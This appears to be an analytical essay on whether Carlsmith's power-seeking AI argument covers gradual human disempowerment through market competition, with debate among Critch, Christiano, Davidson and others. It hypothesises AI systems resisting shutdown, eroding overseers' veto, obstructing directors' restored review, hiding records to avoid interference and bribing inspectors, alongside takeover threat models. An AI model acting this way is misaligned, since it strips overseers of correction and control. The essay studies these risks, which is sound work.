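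In the paper-clip example, Bob is both designer and user, but a freight firm is more likely to buy its AI from a developer. If the developer trained the system to refuse bribery and the firm talked it into paying the inspector anyway, the firm intended the bribe and the developer didn't. Carlsmith's wording suggests that the developer's intention is the one that counts, which would make the bribe unintended. One could also trace the bribe to a fault in the AI's objectives, that it is too willing to obey, so premise 4 could cover it. If the firm's intention counts instead, premise 4 doesn't cover the bribe. This difficulty doesn't arise for most of the competition route, because buying depots and dismissing reviewers are lawful acts that neither the developer nor the firm objects to.

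An owner might also intend something much worse than a bribe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned AI pursues human goals by definition, so the few people who controlled a very powerful one could use it to dominate everyone else. Premise 4 doesn't cover this either, since the AI is doing what they want. But this is power concentration rather than the competition route, because a few people still hold power at the end.

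### What if people see it coming?

The managers in the freight example might fully understand what will happen if every firm drops review. Katja Grace describes a similar choice in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), a blog post on the AI Impacts website. Bob is considering buying an AI to devise strategy for his business, which would thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if enough people buy such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. In the end, the systems devote the universe's resources to keeping many twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

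Grace calls this "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy" and asks whether it is misuse (the people involved wanted the bad outcome), misalignment (the AI wanted it) or an accident. She thinks none of these labels fits well, because Bob knowingly chose the outcome, it satisfied the AI's strange values, and the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob may have made an error.

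Carlsmith discussed the case with Grace. He counts a system's power-seeking as unintended even if its designers were reckless, and this seems to apply to Bob as well. Bob's AI also has objectives of its own and gathers resources to serve them, so premise 4 covers it.

The ruling on Bob's case does not bring the freight world under premise 4. The freight managers foresee a loss of human control, don't want it, and go ahead anyway, so if Bob's case is unintended, theirs is too. But premise 4 also requires that the AI actively try to gain or keep power in ways nobody intended, and that it do so because of problems with its objectives. Bob's AI meets both conditions, while the freight AI meets neither. The freight world would fall under premise 4 only if the managers' decision to stop checking counted as a defect in the AI, and by that standard almost any regretted use of a machine would count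 as misalignment.

A different difficulty arises when nobody has any relevant intention. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo's designers intended it to play well, though they didn't foresee each of its moves. But if a robot's designers never thought about asteroids, the question of whether they intended it to respond in a particular way to an asteroid impact may have no answer. Carlsmith suggests asking whether they *would* have wanted the behaviour.

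In the freight world, this problem gets worse with time. In the first year without review, the owner can still say whether a new route or a price rise is what she had in mind. Thirty years later, the AI may be making agreements with other firms' AI that she couldn't follow even if someone explained them to her. She has no view about these agreements, and it is unclear what she would think if she understood them, because understanding them might take years and change what she wants. It may still be true by then that each AI does what its operator intends, but this is much less informative than it was at the start.

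### Companies with hardly any people in them

Carlsmith counts nations, companies and even parent-teacher associations as "human" agents if people are a central part of them, but adds that being "human" in this sense doesn't make them harmless. He notes that human abilities and values constrain today's companies in ways that wouldn't apply to fully "non-human" corporations. A freight company with three directors, two lawyers and ten thousand AI agents is hard to classify as "human" or "non-human".

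If the company is a human agent, its growth is a case of people seeking power, and premise 4 doesn't apply. But premise 4 could apply if the company is itself an AI system. It could be one APS system made up of many programs, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive. He also thinks agent-like behaviour might emerge from programs interacting in ways nobody planned.

Suppose the directors decide to bring back human review. The contracts program, which must prevent breaches, reports that the delay from review would break 4,000 delivery agreements. The finance program must protect the company's credit rating, so it withholds the money for new staff. The recruitment program may fill only funded posts, so it hires no one. Each program is following an instruction a director once gave it. No director intended the company as a whole to resist human control, but it does, because its objectives conflict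 with what the directors now want. If the company counts as an APS system, this looks a lot like misaligned power-seeking.

One could reply that an obedient program would follow the directors' new decision over their old instructions. If so, the reviewers come back and the puzzle is resolved. It remains only if the programs treat standing orders as binding, as departments of a large human organisation sometimes do.

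Carlsmith's remark about people whose work doesn't constrain a system suggests a test. People are still a central part of the company if it would change course when its directors disagreed with it, but probably not if the directors only sign what the programs put in front of them. Carlsmith doesn't apply the remark to whole companies and might not accept this extension of his view. The test also makes the answer a matter of degree, and the answer could change over a company's life.

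Kulveit and colleagues mention the more extreme possibility that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. A company that owns itself in this way has no operator whose intentions it could carry out, so it no longer fits the pure competition route. Whether it fits premise 4 depends on what the people who set it up intended. If they meant it to buy out its shareholders one day, its independence was intended. If they only meant it to deliver freight, it may be the kind of system that premise 4 describes.

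An obedient AI might also build a disobedient one. Carlsmith writes that if one system builds another that is misaligned for reasons unrelated to the first system's objectives, the first system's alignment hasn't failed. But the new system still has faulty objectives, and premise 4 covers it if someone deploys it and it seeks power on a large scale.

### AI that encourages people to depend on it

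Carlsmith's examples of unintended power-seeking include AI systems trying to "increase human reliance on them". Suppose two AI systems plan freight routes. The first does it so well that the staff gradually forget how. The second also plans well, but it writes its records in a form that only it can easily use, because it meets its targets more often when nobody interferes. Premise 4 doesn't cover the first system, because that system isn't trying to make people rely on it. The premise can cover the second if the effects add up to enough damage, even if each step is small and the system never lies.

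The two companies might look the same to an outsider, since both have staff who can't manage without the AI. They differ in why the staff became dependent, which a careful human reviewer might have found out. The more oversight firms drop, the harder it becomes to tell whether they are in Carlsmith's scenario or on the competition route.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. It argues that a single AI with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare could still erode people's ability to override it. The paper treats human override as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is, so even a benevolent agent has a reason to manage the people who hold the veto. It presents this process as independent of the competitive drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although in both cases people end up with only formal authority.

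The paper says that the agent's goal isn't misaligned, which suggests that premise 4 doesn't apply. But Carlsmith thinks objectives can specify which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable. By his standard, an objective that lets an AI weaken its overseers' veto is probably missing something, even if it describes human welfare perfectly. If the designers didn't intend the result, premise 4 would apply.

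These cases can be sorted as follows, assuming that the effects are large enough to matter.

| Case | Does premise 4 cover it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Firms drop review, and the AI follows lawful orders | No | The operators intend whatever power the AI gains |
| A few owners use loyal AI to dominate everyone else | No | The AI does what they want |
| Bob buys an AI that he expects to take over, as in Grace's example | Yes | The AI seeks power for objectives of its own |
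| An AI works to make its users dependent on it | Yes | Nobody intended its efforts to gain influence |
| A firm orders something that the AI's developer tried to rule out | Undecided | Whether the firm's or the developer's intention counts |
| The AI makes decisions that no person understands | Undecided | What the operator would have wanted |
| A company has almost no people in it | Undecided | Whether the company is itself an AI system |

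The last two cases arise late in the process, when little oversight is left. A freight firm with an active owner and clear orders is clearly outside premise 4. As the owner loses track of the business and its staff disappear, the same firm could become one of the undecided cases, even if nobody changes the AI's instructions.

### The route doesn't depend on instrumental convergence

Disempowerment through competition doesn't require instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any objective gives an agent a reason to seek power. It can happen even if no AI has goals beyond what its operator asked for.

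Thorstad's June 2026 paper criticises instrumental convergence in detail. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. He thinks Carlsmith's argument needs a stronger claim than either, that many agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Leading arguments for both premise 3 and premise 4 appeal to instrumental convergence, and he finds that the usual defences don't establish it in this strong form.

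One defence is that it's difficult to give an AI the right goals. Thorstad accepts that training will often produce slightly wrong goals, but an AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea isn't a danger to humanity. For the defence to work, AI systems would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it outweighs everything. To show that modern systems are less crude than this, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

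This is fairly weak evidence, because the answer shows only that the model understands what people would object to, which Carlsmith already expects of advanced AI. He worries about whether the AI will pursue the right objectives for their own sake. Thorstad's broader point is that small errors in an AI's goals don't show that larger and more dangerous ones are likely, and that point doesn't depend on the chatbot.

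Another defence rests on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They imply, roughly, that under most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and being switched off removes nearly all of them. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on and choose one of four other states to remain in. If five different values are assigned to the five states at random, shutdown gets the highest value one time in five, and the agent prefers to stay on in the other four cases.

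Thorstad's reply is to replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 16 states and the room still has four, the best state is in Dreamland in 16 deals out of 20, so by the same reasoning as before, 80 percent of agents would choose Dreamland. If that conclusion is right, the danger is easy to fix. It may be wrong because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. Thorstad also argues that an AI's values aren't dealt at random. Most people would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her, and a longer list of crimes they could commit against her doesn't make them much more likely to choose one.

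Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Thorstad attacks. Responding to earlier work by Thorstad and by Dmitri Gallow, he proposes formal definitions of power and shows that power, so defined, helps agents with a wide range of final goals. But he also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the thesis may predict less than its supporters hope. He thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

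Carlsmith has also shifted, and says in his 2025 essay that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI might see some benefit in taking power and still decide against it because it is satisfied with things as they are, objects to what it would have to do, or fears the consequences of failure. But he thinks even a weak form of the thesis would be enough if taking over were extremely easy and there were many ways to do it.

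If Thorstad is right, premises 3 and 4 lose much of their support, and the estimate for the six-premise argument should fall. Misalignment might still be dangerous for other reasons. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), who argue for catastrophic risk from misaligned AI without relying on instrumental convergence. The support for the competition route would not change.

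The growth formula in the freight example doesn't require firms to want power, because if firms without review grow faster, they take a larger share of the market whatever their owners care about. Companies with very different aims do all want money and market share, which one might call instrumental convergence applied to firms, but this is easy to observe in how companies behave and doesn't have to be inferred from an abstract theorem.

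The competition route could still make instrumental convergence matter more. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A freight AI would have to work hard to gain power while a human reviews every shipment. Once the reviewers are gone and the company can't run without the AI, it would face far fewer obstacles if it developed objectives of its own.

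## Why did the argument's author leave this route out?

Carlsmith knew in 2021 that his six premises covered only part of what could go wrong. He wrote that their version of the worry about AI is "not the only version" and that there are lots of other ways to be worried, even about existential catastrophe. He also knew that Andrew Critch thought researchers should concentrate on a different part of the problem, and he recorded his disagreement in a footnote. He explained more of his thinking in 2025.

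### The scope of the 2021 report

Carlsmith sets aside most of the broader problem of making AI go well and focuses on whether AI systems behave as their designers intend. He thinks that if nobody can get them to do that, good outcomes will be hard to reach whatever else people do.

Carlsmith narrows the subject again, to power-seeking, because an AI that wanted to keep its power would work against the people trying to stop it, and might be cleverer than they are. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. He considered discussing catastrophic behaviour in general, but thought that too broad, partly because not every catastrophe grows the way power-seeking does.

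Competition has features of both sides of this contrast. Nobody in the freight industry is trying to remove humans from control, so there is no opponent. But competition resists correction in a way that contamination doesn't, because a firm that brings back its reviewers loses customers to its rivals. Market pressure is probably easier to deal with than a hostile AI, since it can't hide from inspectors or plan its way around a new law, although the firms that benefit from it might do both.

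Carlsmith also says that he isn't assuming humans should always keep power. He wants to avoid disempowerment "imposed on us by artificial systems we've lost control over". In the freight world, people lose power because they compete with each other using systems that obey them.

Carlsmith and Critch disagree about how many people and AI systems to consider at once. In 2020, Critch and David Krueger proposed a framework that distinguishes one person delegating work to one system from several people sharing a system, and from many people each delegating to systems that then interact. Carlsmith's report is about aligning an AI with one designer or a group of designers. Critch wanted to prioritize the case of many people and many systems, which includes the competition route.

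In a footnote, Carlsmith says he disagrees and would feel "substantially better about the situation" if the problem of one person and one system were solved, but he won't argue the point there. He could feel better and still think that a serious problem would remain. The footnote explains his priorities but gives no reason to think that competition among aligned systems is safe.

### Where competition does appear

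Carlsmith's report discusses competition repeatedly, but always as a reason people might deploy AI that turns out to be misaligned. His main discussion compares the problem to climate change. A company that deploys a risky system gets the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Each deployment may add only a little risk, but many small risks can add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused. One important difference, he notes, is that the people making the decision could suffer badly and soon if things went wrong.

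He then describes a race between developers. Time spent on safety can't be spent on making systems more capable, so a developer who would otherwise be careful may cut corners to keep its position. Its competitors respond by taking more risk, which puts more pressure on the first developer. If the careful developers refuse to join in, the least careful developers may end up with the most powerful systems.

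Carlsmith doesn't think this has to happen. Drug companies compete hard to be first, but he points out that the industry hasn't obviously abandoned safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability keep the minimum standard high. He cautions that "abstract, game-theoretical models" differ from political reality. The same caution applies to the growth formula for freight firms.

Carlsmith comes closest to the competition route in an analogy about chimpanzees. Scientists breed chimps that are cleverer than humans and can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns in return for food and entertainment. People who refuse to use them lose senate races and fall behind business rivals, so more and more people rely on the chimps. Up to this point, the story could be about obedient AI. But the chimps don't care about helping humans for its own sake, and Carlsmith worries that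 they will eventually get an opportunity to seize power for themselves.

Competition also affects whether people can repair the damage. Carlsmith uses the common term "alignment tax" for the extra money spent, or capability given up, to make an AI safe. A high tax puts careful people at a disadvantage, including those using aligned AI to defend against misaligned AI.

The cost of human review is separate from the alignment tax, the extra cost of an AI that reliably follows orders. Suppose a reliable AI costs a freight firm 100 per shipment, an unreliable one costs 90, and human review adds 15 to either. The alignment tax is 10, which gives firms a reason to buy the unreliable system. If researchers bring the price of the reliable system down to 90, that reason disappears, but a firm that keeps its reviewers still pays 105 per shipment while a rival without them pays 90. In Carlsmith's report,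 competition causes harm through the alignment tax, whereas the competition route requires only that firms save money by dropping human review. Better alignment may even strengthen the case for dropping it, because reviewers will find fewer problems.

### Christiano's case for putting alignment first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Carlsmith cites often, did argue the point with Critch at length in the comments below Critch's 2021 essay. Christiano mostly works on what he calls intent alignment. He told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. He also said that AI could go badly in other ways.

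Christiano takes competition seriously too. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the pressure to develop AI was, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem". He imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up some of what AI could do for them. Refusing is presumably much harder if a rival is going to approve.

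In the comments, Christiano objected that the companies in Critch's production web are simply misaligned. He argued that a company that served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then pass the proceeds on to its shareholders. He asked when and why such a company would start using its resources against their interests.

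Critch answered with the story of boards that tell their automated chief executives to stop checking in. Christiano wasn't persuaded. He said a system that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

Part of this dispute is over the word "aligned". Christiano asks whether a system is aligned, while Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly perfect as perfect. He points out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. This applies to a company only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them, and a loyal AI that noticed the drift would presumably report it.

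Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a few people could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that competition leaves them too little time to do it. If the correction would take a large share of the effort that went into training it, the problem looks much more like the one Christiano works on.

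They also disagreed about how quickly people with ordinary human values would lose ground. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average saver reinvests 99 percent of income and he reinvests only 95 percent. By the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger, he estimated, his share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the loss is actually smaller:

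remaining share = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

He would have lost about a third of his share while becoming thousands of times richer, which makes his point slightly stronger. But his point depends on saving being the only difference between him and his rivals, whereas the firms in the freight example differ in cost and speed.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought the early years were more dangerous. He expected organisations that cared only about growth to cooperate especially well with each other, and expected other organisations to copy them or invest in them. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He argued that American manufacturers who gave their best ideas to Chinese competitors would do worse than those who sold their ideas, so he couldn't see why firms devoted to production would cooperate better than the countries they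 came from. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That could happen, but it doesn't explain why firms that care only about growth would be better at making such agreements. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point.

Much of the rest was about what a new researcher should work on. Critch argued that the largest technology companies already want AI that does what they ask, so an extra person could do more good by studying how AI-equipped companies and countries might bargain with each other. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet and that a field takes time to build. He also thought companies might be satisfied with AI that only appeared to do a good job, so commercial motives might not make it safe.

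Critch's priorities reflected his view of the odds. He gave at least a 10 percent chance that two or more rival cultures would give up control of their technology this century to the point of human extinction, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. Carlsmith's argument also covers takeovers by many systems, so the 3 percent figure isn't Critch's estimate for it.

By the end, Critch and Christiano's views were closer than they had seemed. Critch wrote that failing to cooperate *on alignment* was the problem, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said this meant they broadly agreed. Critch had already written in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that changing individual AI systems and reducing competitive pressure are "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary".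 One could agree with Christiano about whether alignment is the best use of a researcher's time and with Critch about whether aligned AI would be enough, because these are separate questions.

### What Carlsmith added in 2025

Carlsmith returned to the question of scope in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. A "loss of control" happens when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and leave humans sidelined or dead.

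The new definition mentions users, which settles the case where a freight firm wants a bribe that its AI's developer tried to rule out. The firm intended the bribe, so the AI hasn't gone rogue. The new definition therefore excludes slightly more than the old one appeared to.

Carlsmith also explicitly excludes the competition route. If people voluntarily, meaning without manipulation or coercion, give AI so much power that it ends up running civilisation, and it never goes rogue, he doesn't call that a loss of control. People might hand over power because it is useful, for instance by making an AI the chief executive of a company, or because some AI systems deserve moral consideration, and with it certain freedoms and resources.

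Carlsmith says that the outcome of such transfers "can still be bad", but he thinks discussions of alignment have been "too interested" in preventing this kind of badness. His complaint is that people confuse the problem of stopping AI from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure that things go well when AI has power it was meant to have. He isn't dismissing gradual disempowerment. Elsewhere in the essay he criticises the idea that alignment researchers must build an AI so perfectly matched to human values that people could safely leave the whole future to it.

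Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not sufficient, and Carlsmith largely agrees. He writes that his version of solving alignment isn't "enough on its own", especially under sustained competitive pressure. One developer might solve the problem while less careful rivals hold most of the power, or might find a method too expensive to use in a race. He also cites Kulveit and colleagues when he says that a solution wouldn't necessarily make people comfortable handing everything over to AI.

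He has two reasons for not demanding more. He wants to keep his series to the technical side of the problem, since aligning an AI is a different task from deciding what to do with it. He also finds some ways of stabilising the world frightening, particularly those that rely on heavy top-down control, because a government strong enough to end all dangerous competition would itself be dangerous.

Voluntary transfers still matter to Carlsmith because they make it easier for AI to go rogue successfully. At one extreme, an AI with almost no power escapes from a laboratory and takes over. At the other, AI already runs the companies, courts and armies when it starts to disobey. The freight world is like the second case just before the AI disobeys. Carlsmith worries about what the AI might do next, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the damage may already be done.

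He mainly hopes that people who solve alignment will get safe and extremely capable AI help with everything that follows. He calls this a "transition benefit", and his examples include better governance, better coordination between rivals and wiser decisions about what to do next. If competition is the danger, an honest AI that could design a workable treaty would be very useful.

But Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved when some people *could* get this help, whether or not they use it. A freight company might own an AI that could draft an excellent international agreement but use it to plan deliveries instead. The help also has to come while governments can still enforce an agreement. Carlsmith pictures people who keep trying to understand their situation and make real choices, with AI as a wise assistant. Competition could erode that arrangement, and his essay leaves open what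 would protect it.

### Two complaints about the omission

Carlsmith was estimating the risk from one route and said so, so leaving out another does not in itself make his argument wrong. The omission matters more if competition also affects the probabilities inside his argument. His 40 percent for premise 5 partly reflects the chance that people would respond to serious failures with product recalls, new laws and better safety standards. He mentions nuclear accidents, after which countries such as the United States used less nuclear power. Responses like these require people who can work out what failed and manage without it. If competition has already removed those people, misaligned AI would be harder to stop, and the figure for premise 5 should be higher. Carlsmith allows for some of this when he notes that misaligned AI could take over automated infrastructure more easily than infrastructure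 that needs human workers, but it is unclear how much this affected his estimate.

Another complaint is that readers mistake the estimate for the total risk from AI. Carlsmith's title names power-seeking AI, and he states the limits of his figures, but people repeat a number more readily than its caveats. He also sums up the danger as humanity being "permanently and involuntarily disempowered by AI systems we've lost control over". Someone who skipped the definitions could easily think this described the freight world.

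Carlsmith encourages the same reading when he writes that if he learned that one or more of his premises were false, he would feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century. The passage is about power-seeking AI, and if he means only that danger, hardly anyone would dispute the remark. If he means AI in general, he is making the substantial claim that the routes he left out are much less dangerous than the one he studied. His footnote about Critch suggests that he believes something like this. But he doesn't defend it in either place, and someone could accept all six of his probabilities and still think the risk from the other routes was large.

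## Would owners with loyal AI advisers really lose control?

The freight company no longer has human reviewers, but it still has shareholders. Its AI does what they want, and presumably they want dividends. Tom Davidson emphasizes the role of such owners in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people will stop earning wages. But some people would still own the companies, and he finds it hard to see how owners with truthful AI advisers would lose control of them. He calls his notes very rough and says he wrote them in a couple of days. Some of the paper's authors replied in the comments, and the exchange tests the competition route harder than the paper does.

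### Income without wages

Suppose the freight company takes in 100 a year and pays 60 to its staff and 40 to its shareholders. Once AI does all the work, the 60 goes partly to the shareholders and partly to the firms that supply chips and electricity, which have shareholders of their own. As long as AI systems can't own anything, all the money ends up with people. Davidson concludes that people's share of total income doesn't have to fall, though it would come from capital instead of work.

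He also considers AI systems that earn wages. Anyone can build more computers, so if AI labour paid well, people would run more AI systems until the wages barely covered the cost of running them. An AI that spends everything it earns on computing power can't accumulate wealth. If AI systems did earn more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

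A commenter objected that by the same reasoning no company could grow, because competition pushes revenue down towards costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and build a lasting lead. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to costs, but expected them to come close. The commenter also thought machine income would be hard to tax, since an AI business could pass off its own consumption as investment. That is a problem if AI systems want things for themselves, but loyal ones would spend the money on whatever their owners wanted.

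Davidson's best point is that competition gives nobody a reason to give ownership to AI systems. He writes that he could compete without any oversight, "by letting my AIs make me as much money as possible". The freight firms that drop review would grow just as fast if all their profit went to a retired teacher. So the growth formula can show that human review disappears from a market, but not that human ownership does.

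This protects humanity as a whole better than it protects most people. Davidson says that only a small fraction of humans own much capital, and he expects economic power to become very concentrated. If a handful of families owned everything, the human share would still be 100 percent. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment all involve either misaligned AI or this kind of concentration. He sketches one remedy, in which the state could tax AI and give everybody a fund that they must keep invested, spending only the interest. Their income from it wouldn't depend on a new round of redistribution every year.

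### What a small leak does

Suppose that humans own everything at the start, and that each year 2 percent of whatever they still own passes to entities answerable to no human, such as companies that own themselves. The human share after *t* years is

share(t) = (1 − leak)^t

About 36 percent is left after 50 years if the leak is 2 percent a year, and all of it is left if nothing leaks, however little the owners understand about their businesses.

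| Leak per year | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 28% | 8% | under 1% |

People might not notice that anything was wrong. If total wealth grew by 5 percent a year and humans lost 2 percent of their share each year, human wealth would still be about four times larger after 50 years.

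A single loss is much less dangerous than a leak. If a bad law cost people 30 percent of everything once, they would keep the other 70 percent. A 2 percent leak does the same damage in about 18 years and then carries on. Taxes can stop the decline, though. If the state reclaims a fixed fraction of the ownerless wealth each year, the human share settles at

reclaimed fraction ÷ (reclaimed fraction + leak)

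If 2 percent of human wealth leaks to AIs each year, a tax that reclaims 2 percent of the AIs' wealth each year holds the human share at half, and a tax that reclaims 18 percent holds it at 90 percent. But people's wealth would then depend on the state continuing to collect the tax.

Davidson's dispute with the paper is about what could move property out of human ownership when AI is loyal. Loyal AI doesn't steal, so in a world where humans own everything, somebody has to set up the first ownerless company, leave it property, or change the law so that it can buy some. For humans to lose control, competition has to give people a reason to keep doing such things, or give ownerless companies some advantage that human owners can't match.

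### Owning what you don't understand

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, answered the point about ownership in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, he said, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly failed to get a share of the vast new wealth it created. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He fears that people will end up as the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand, and that the state may stop respecting their property.

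Duvenaud also admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to collect some small rent forever. The aristocrats in his example didn't have loyal and brilliant financial advisers. With such advisers, they would have heard about cotton mills early and invested in them. Davidson similarly replies that AI could invest people's money much as venture capitalists do now.

Good advice isn't always enough, because the law may stop people from acting on it. One commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson thought the rules would favour the humans who are allowed to invest. That seems right, and it means control would shift from most people to a few people, but not from humans to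 AI systems.

In the comments, Kulveit emphasised the role of the state more. Property rights exist because governments enforce them, even if they feel solid in Britain and America. Davidson asked why people would depend on this enforcement more than they do already. The reply was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, and if nobody can earn wages, everybody is in the pensioner's position.

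Kulveit's historical example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from officials who collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century, when he had a lot of say over how the money was spent. The officials still collect in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to the money. Human owners could likewise keep their titles while losing control of what they own.

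A commenter drew a different lesson from this example, arguing that English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II fled into exile, and the execution of Louis XVI in France showed British monarchs what might happen if they resisted. On this reading, a peaceful surrender by human owners would follow a violent AI takeover somewhere else, which is much closer to Carlsmith's scenario. Kings also lost their power to people who wanted it, such as landowners, merchants and voters, whereas the AI in the freight world doesn't want the shareholders' power. The history of kings therefore explains how someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but not why loyal AI would bring this about.

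Duvenaud expects trouble mostly in a later phase. He thinks people might enjoy luxury flats and cheap services for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land or energy would run short. An acre that keeps a few families comfortable could instead power computers running millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might come to see the families as "criminally decadent". By then the families would have little to bargain with. But this requires someone to prefer the digital minds to the families. Either AI systems want this for themselves, in which case they aren't simply serving their operators, or other humans want it.

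### Can people copy whatever wins?

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished whether human labour can compete from whether human values can. He thinks human labour will clearly become uncompetitive in the long run, but human values could still compete if capable AI worked to promote them. Similarly, parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't have to be good at fighting, because the guard supplies the labour and the parents' values direct it.

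The claim that good values suffer no built-in disadvantage of this kind is called the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". This means roughly resources and position that can serve many purposes later. "Stealing" means copying. If an ownerless company does well by buying ports, the freight company's shareholders can tell their AI to buy ports too. Both companies then grow at the same rate, and there is no leak.

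Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he has discussed several ways it could fail. One is that people also want to enjoy life. In his example, unaligned AI starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining influence over the future, while humans have 99 percent but spend only a tenth of it this way. The AI could then end up with nearly 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. He considers this a one-time disadvantage for humans, because the people who care about the long term can keep up from then on.

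The disadvantage could also recur every year. Suppose human-owned freight firms and ownerless ones both earn a 10 percent return, but the human-owned firms pay out 2 percentage points of it for their shareholders to live on. They grow 8 percent a year while the ownerless firms grow 10 percent. If ownerless firms start with 1 percent of the market, they have about 2.5 percent after 50 years and reach half only after 250. Even with a 10 percent start, they would need about 120 years. Human owners would therefore lose share even with fully loyal AI, but much more slowly than in the table, where 2 percent of *all* human wealth is lost each year from the first year. People would lose that much by 2070 only if they were handing over property themselves.

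In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach to alignment, doubted that people with helpful AI would copy winning strategies successfully. He argued that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, which a competitor that doesn't defer to a user can exploit. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that acts on what its user would want after reflection, including staying in control of a company and its profits, rather than one that follows narrow instructions. He added that a user may not be able to tell whether she is in control, so an AI that respects her wish to be in control can't rely only on what she says about it.

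An AI adviser can be loyal in two different ways. Suppose the freight company's owner says, "Never bother me with the details again." An AI of the kind Christiano describes would still warn her before signing a contract that made it impossible to replace the management, while an AI that took her at her word would sign without warning her. Both do what their operator intends in the ordinary sense, so the competition route allows for either. Davidson's objections are much stronger if owners have the kind that warns them.

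Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two ways competition can go wrong. An arms race leaves both countries worse off, since both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. Both therefore have a reason to sign an agreement that ends it, and better technology might help them make one that holds. He is optimistic that coordination will prevent many such races.

Coordination of that sort doesn't help when the strategy-stealing assumption fails. Carlsmith's main example is a competitor with what he calls locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Someone who wants to use the galaxy for anything else can't copy this strategy, because it would destroy the galaxy. The locust wouldn't sign a treaty to slow down, because it wants nothing else. Carlsmith also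 lists more ordinary disadvantages. Decent people may refuse to lie or to use strategies that cause suffering, they have frail bodies to protect, and reckless competitors save time by not asking whether they are making a mistake.

People could still stop such a competitor, but only by preventing anyone from creating it or by limiting its growth, which would take the kind of top-down control that Carlsmith finds frightening. He suspects the assumption is false in important ways, and he thinks this is the cleanest way to frame the worry that something would still be wrong after people had solved technical alignment. However, his talk was about the very long run and set aside the next hundred years. In the nearer future, an ownerless company could exist only if a loyal AI's operator set it up and then gave up control. A founder could do this by ordering a company to expand forever and naming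 no heir. The growth figures suggest that one founder doing this wouldn't matter much for a century or so, but that it would matter if many did.

### Who decides what people want?

Davidson expects human owners to keep control of culture as consumers. AI may produce nearly all the films, news and arguments, but if people have the money, producers have to make what people will pay for. Some people will fall for addictive or manipulative material, as they do already, but Davidson thinks they will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing.

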